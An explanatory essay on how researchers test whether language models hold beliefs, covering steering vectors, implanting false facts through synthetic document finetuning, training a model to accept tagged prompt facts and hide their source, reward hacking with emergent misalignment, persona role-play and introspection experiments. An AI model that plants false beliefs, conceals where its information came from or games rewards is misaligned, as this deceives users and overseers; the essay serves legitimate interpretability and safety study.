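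A steering vector that raises a model's honesty score isn't necessarily the model's own representation of honesty. The score is a single number, so for any one prompt, the table of its sensitivities to the activations has one row. With 4,096 activations, the table's null space, the set of directions that leave the score unchanged to first order, has at least 4,095 dimensions. Many vectors can therefore raise the score equally while differing in their other effects. Measuring more of those effects would rule out some alternatives.

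### Strengthening one of two answers

Steering can still show that a representation affects a decision. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models questions along with false claims, such as that the capital of France is New York. To measure how strongly the activations encoded each candidate answer, they copied the activations into a second run with the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x", replacing the activations for "x". They then checked whether the model mentioned Paris or New York.

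Strengthening the candidate that the model had not chosen moved the scores towards it in 66.7–85.4% of cases, depending on the model and the task, compared with 50% by chance. Unrelated vectors had no similar effect. A case counted as a success if the gap between the two scores shifted towards the strengthened candidate, even if the final answer stayed the same.

This is good evidence that these representations help determine the answer, but calling them beliefs requires a broad definition. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use "belief" for a representation that guides the response, whether or not the model takes it to be true. Under that definition, a model that represents New York as a possible answer but outputs Paris could have a belief in New York, though a weaker one than its belief in Paris.

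### Implanting a false fact

Researchers can also try to give a model a new belief and see how far its effects spread. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of giving a model a belief, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. The first was a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), the most persuasive of 20 candidates. The second edited the model's weights directly with AlphaEdit. The third, *synthetic document finetuning*, trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated a false claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

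One false fact was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test generality, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. To test robustness, they told the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to criticize a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. They also used truth probes to compare the model's representation of the claim with those of real facts.

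Direct editing did poorly throughout. The prompted model usually applied the false fact in related tasks, and standard truth probes usually classified the fact as true, but the model often dropped it when challenged. Training on documents worked best, though its success depended on how plausible the falsehood was.

| Kind of falsehood | Example | Under challenge, after training on documents | Stricter probe |
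|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually kept | Missed every one |
| Earlier event | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually kept | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually kept | Detected |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often abandoned | Detected |

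The researchers trained the stricter probe on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 true and 20 false facts implanted together. They trained it to find any direction that separated the false implanted facts from true statements, then tested it on a fact left out of its training. The successes with events after the model's training data ended are the easiest to explain, because the model had no earlier knowledge for the documents to overcome, so the successes with the three earlier events are more impressive.

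Even when the stricter probe detects a falsehood, the model may still believe it. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and suspect that the probe detected a trace of this wording. The probe also responded to features associated with hypothetical scenarios, which suggests disbelief more strongly.

The robustness tests measure how firmly a model holds a belief, so a model that abandons a claim may still have believed it weakly. A reasonable believer might also become less confident after being told that its training contained a falsehood, because that is evidence. Still, a comparison with an ordinary model suggests that the trained models were not merely pretending. When the researchers told the ordinary model to pretend that the claim was true, it did well on open-ended questions but badly when told to scrutinize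 its own reasoning.

Some models seemed to believe the claim in one context but not another. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. This resembles Egan's cases of fragmented belief. For a fixed number of documents, greater variety barely affected performance on direct questions but greatly improved it on questions that required using the fact elsewhere. Testing with direct questions alone would therefore have missed much of what the training changed.

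### Believing whatever the prompt says

Training on documents requires a separate run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid this by teaching one model to believe any fact that appeared in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag, then tested it with new false facts.

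A response counted as showing belief if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Part of this rise reflects whether the model mentioned its source. In a separate test, the original model acted on the fact in 30% of responses, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. When a user pushed back, the trained model gave up the fact more readily than models trained on that fact alone.

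Sutradhar and Roger next rewarded the model for using the facts without mentioning where they came from. Its scores rose on most tests, but the reward could have taught it to hide the source without making it believe the facts more strongly. So they also checked which words could be read from its middle layers while it answered. Words such as "false" and "wrong" were no more prominent for the tagged falsehoods than for true facts. They had not trained the model to avoid these internal signs, so this is better evidence of belief than the scores. But a model could disbelieve a claim without representing the word "false" in a way this method can detect.

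### Stated views and later learning

A model can pass behavioural tests for an implanted belief without that belief affecting what it learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Training a model to do this can lead to *emergent misalignment*, harmful behaviour in areas unrelated to the training. Telling the model during training that the exploits are acceptable prevents this wider harmful behaviour, presumably because using them no longer implies that the model is a bad actor.

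Jose and Stastny tried to produce the same protection in advance by training models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models described reward hacking favourably and were more approving of their own exploits, but they still became broadly misaligned when later trained to reward hack. The documents could steer later learning predictably when they introduced a new association, but their effects were unpredictable when they had to override an existing one, such as the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour.

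The view in question is a value judgement, and nobody established that these models were functionally equivalent to models that had really held it. But the result shows in practice why equivalence under training is a separate grade. The models' answers suggested that the documents had worked, but further training revealed that the old association remained.

### Role-playing people from the past

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether taking on a persona changes what a model represents as true or only what it says. The personas were ten historical figures and five generic characters from past eras. The past is useful because researchers know both what is true now and, roughly, what people believed then. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, with repeats on the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

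Sturgeon and colleagues generated 120 statements for each persona in each of several classes. Four of the classes are defined by whether a statement is true today and whether the persona would agree with it, as these examples of theirs for Darwin show.

| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | Light travels through the aether | The Sun orbits the Earth |
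| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison was between the two kinds of falsehood. If a probe's score rose for the aether but not for the orbiting Sun, a general tendency to score falsehoods higher could not explain the rise. Other classes included modern facts the persona could not have known and falsehoods nobody would accept.

The researchers induced the personas in four ways:

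- a detailed system prompt;
- up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, placed in the prompt without naming the person;
- fine-tuning (further training) on 300 answers written in character;
- Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written description of the character's outlook, then on the character's reflections about itself.

They compared these with models that had become misaligned through training on bad medical advice. With the system prompt, the model answered questions about its identity as the persona every time, and after fine-tuning it did so 98.4% of the time.

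The researchers measured representations with a truth probe, scaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, so they retrained the probe for each model whose weights had changed. They measured commitment by having the model assert a claim and then replying, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The results for Llama were as follows.

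| Training | Movement towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.20 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. For Open Character Training, +0.20 is the rise for claims the persona would accept relative to falsehoods it would reject, and the same calculation for ordinary fine-tuning gives −0.03. The paper's headline figure for Open Character Training is lower (+0.124), but it comes from an earlier layer, where a probe trained on plain text failed on chat-formatted text. For emergent misalignment, the probe figure covers statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, while the behavioural tests sampled 13 topics.

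Fine-tuning on the persona's answers gave the model Darwin's voice but changed little else. When challenged about the aether, the model replied as Darwin, "I confess I am no physicist," and largely withdrew the claim. Modesty, which might be part of the character, can't fully explain this, because the fine-tuned models defended claims that were true both then and now 64.9% of the time. For falsehoods the persona would have rejected, the rate was only 0.5%, so the persona made some difference.

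Fine-tuning accounts for little of the apparent partial belief in claims that the persona would accept but that are false today. Training raised their probe score by only 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43. The starting score may have been that high because falsehoods that educated people once accepted sound more plausible than the ones that set the bottom of the scale.

### When behaviour and probes disagree

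Open Character Training and emergent misalignment look similar in behaviour, though Open Character Training led models to defend false claims slightly more often. The probes suggest that emergent misalignment moved the truth representation further. Judging depth only by how often a model defended false claims would have missed this difference.

Probes can also mislead. For some topics, the misaligned models defended and reasoned from falsehoods although the truth score had barely changed. The result depends on the choice of probe too. The cosine similarity between the old and new truth directions was about 0.58 after emergent misalignment and averaged 0.40 after Open Character Training, so a probe trained on the original model may be inaccurate on the new one. On a retrained probe, modern truths that the persona's era rejected scored lower after Open Character Training, but the original probe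 did not show this drop. These models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original, which supports the retrained probe's result.

The two measures did correlate weakly across individual statements (0.21), and the correlation was positive for 14 of the 15 personas. The fine-tuned models defended a persona's claim about 7% of the time when it scored one standard deviation below the mean on the probe, and about 27% of the time when it scored one standard deviation above. A separate direction that distinguished what the persona would accept from what it would reject was almost at right angles to the truth direction, which makes it less likely that the probe was just measuring the persona's opinions.

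Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment changes the model's worldview. The results fit this explanation, but the cases compared also differ greatly in subject matter. Some claims about atrocities involve moral judgement, so the models may have adopted them more easily than claims about the aether, which conflict with settled physics.

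### Asking a model to report a planted state

Testing whether a model's self-reports are accurate requires knowing its actual internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted a known state using a method called *concept injection*. He recorded a model's activations as it read "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average activations for other words, and added the resulting vector to the model's activations during a later conversation. He told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one.

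Claude Opus 4.1 identified the injected concept about 20% of the time with the best layer and injection strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought and named it correctly before mentioning the word in any other way. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. Injections didn't make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. The model often missed weak injections, and strong ones took over the response or made it incoherent. When the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognized the injected concept.

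Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate, to depend causally on the state it describes, to do so through a route inside the network rather than through text the model has already written, and to come from an internal representation of that state. If a vector for bread merely makes a model more likely to say "bread", the model will answer correctly when asked what it is thinking about, without monitoring its own state. Asking first whether there is an injected thought makes it less likely that the model's answers arise this way, though Lindsey accepts that the experiments don't directly demonstrate the fourth condition.

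Other models were better at detecting an injection than at naming it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B detected injections in 53.9% of its usable responses and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%, but their highest rates of naming the right concept were only 13.9% and 12.9%. Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 75% were "apple". Qwen also produced some absurd reports, including one of feeling as though it had hands, which appeared 29% of the time at one setting where detection worked well.

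These models may have detected only that something was unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this with a third condition, in which the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to be obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Two models that had seemed able to detect injections often reported an injection in this condition too. They could not reliably tell injections from manipulation through the prompt, even when given a separate option for reporting the latter. A general sense that something is unusual would be little help in finding out what a model believes about Australia.

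### Reports about beliefs

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models about something closer to belief, namely how strongly their own activations encoded a particular answer to a question. They showed each model 30 example questions labelled by this strength, then asked it to classify new ones as low, medium or high. Accuracy was 42–54%, compared with 33% for guessing.

Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did as well as the models, or better, using the input alone. For a question about France with a false claim about Rome, a classifier that saw only the initial vectors for "France" and "Rome" could predict the label, perhaps from how common the names were. The comparison was uneven because the classifiers had many more training examples than the models. But it shows that a model could score above chance without access to its own state.

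Intervention gives stronger evidence. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues injected the representation of the false answer into Gemma and left the text unchanged, its reports of "high" for that answer rose from 17% to 47%. Injecting an unrelated answer had little effect. The report therefore depends on something inside the model. Singh and colleagues object that the model might still be estimating the label from the two names, and that the injection would then have changed the inputs to that estimate. Both explanations predict the same shift. Finding the part of the network that produces the report could help distinguish them, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) has identified components that influence whether a model reports an injection and where in the text the model says it occurred.

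Asking a model about its state can also change that state. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that when models were asked to rate their own emotional states, the question changed their activations, and the ratings mostly reflected the activations after that change. The same problem arose in the game of twenty questions.

A state can also be present when the model doesn't report it. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, the middle layers often favoured "yes" far more than usual even when the model then denied an injection. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers planted a state associated with pain, which changed a model's behaviour. They could still read the state from the activations where the answer formed, but the model's reports exceeded those in control conditions only once, by 2.2 percentage points. A model might similarly act on a belief that it never reports when asked.

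### What agreement supports

Agreement between two tests is more informative when the tests would fail for different reasons. Suppose a model that does not believe a claim would pass each test 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model would pass both tests 9% of the time. If the same flaw causes both errors, the model could pass both 30% of the time, and the second test would add no evidence.

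A truth probe and a challenge from a user have fairly different weaknesses. The probe might track plausibility instead of truth, but plausibility alone wouldn't make a model keep asserting a claim when challenged. A model may also keep asserting a claim that it doesn't represent as true. When training on documents makes a model use a false claim in distantly related tasks, defend it in debate and represent it like real knowledge, belief is a better explanation than imitation or pretence. Self-reports currently add little evidence because they are unreliable and may depend on cues in the prompt. Agreement between tests also loses its value if researchers train a model to pass one of them and then count that test as evidence.

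Even when all the tests agree, they support a conclusion only about the model, the proposition and the kinds of situation tested. The gravity example shows that a model can use a claim in one situation and reject it in another, and the reward-hacking experiment shows that an older association can remain after the model's stated view changes. To find out whether a model now believes that Sydney is the capital, a researcher would therefore want to vary the task and the pressure on the model, read its activations with a probe trained on other facts, then train it on something new to see which capital it relies on.
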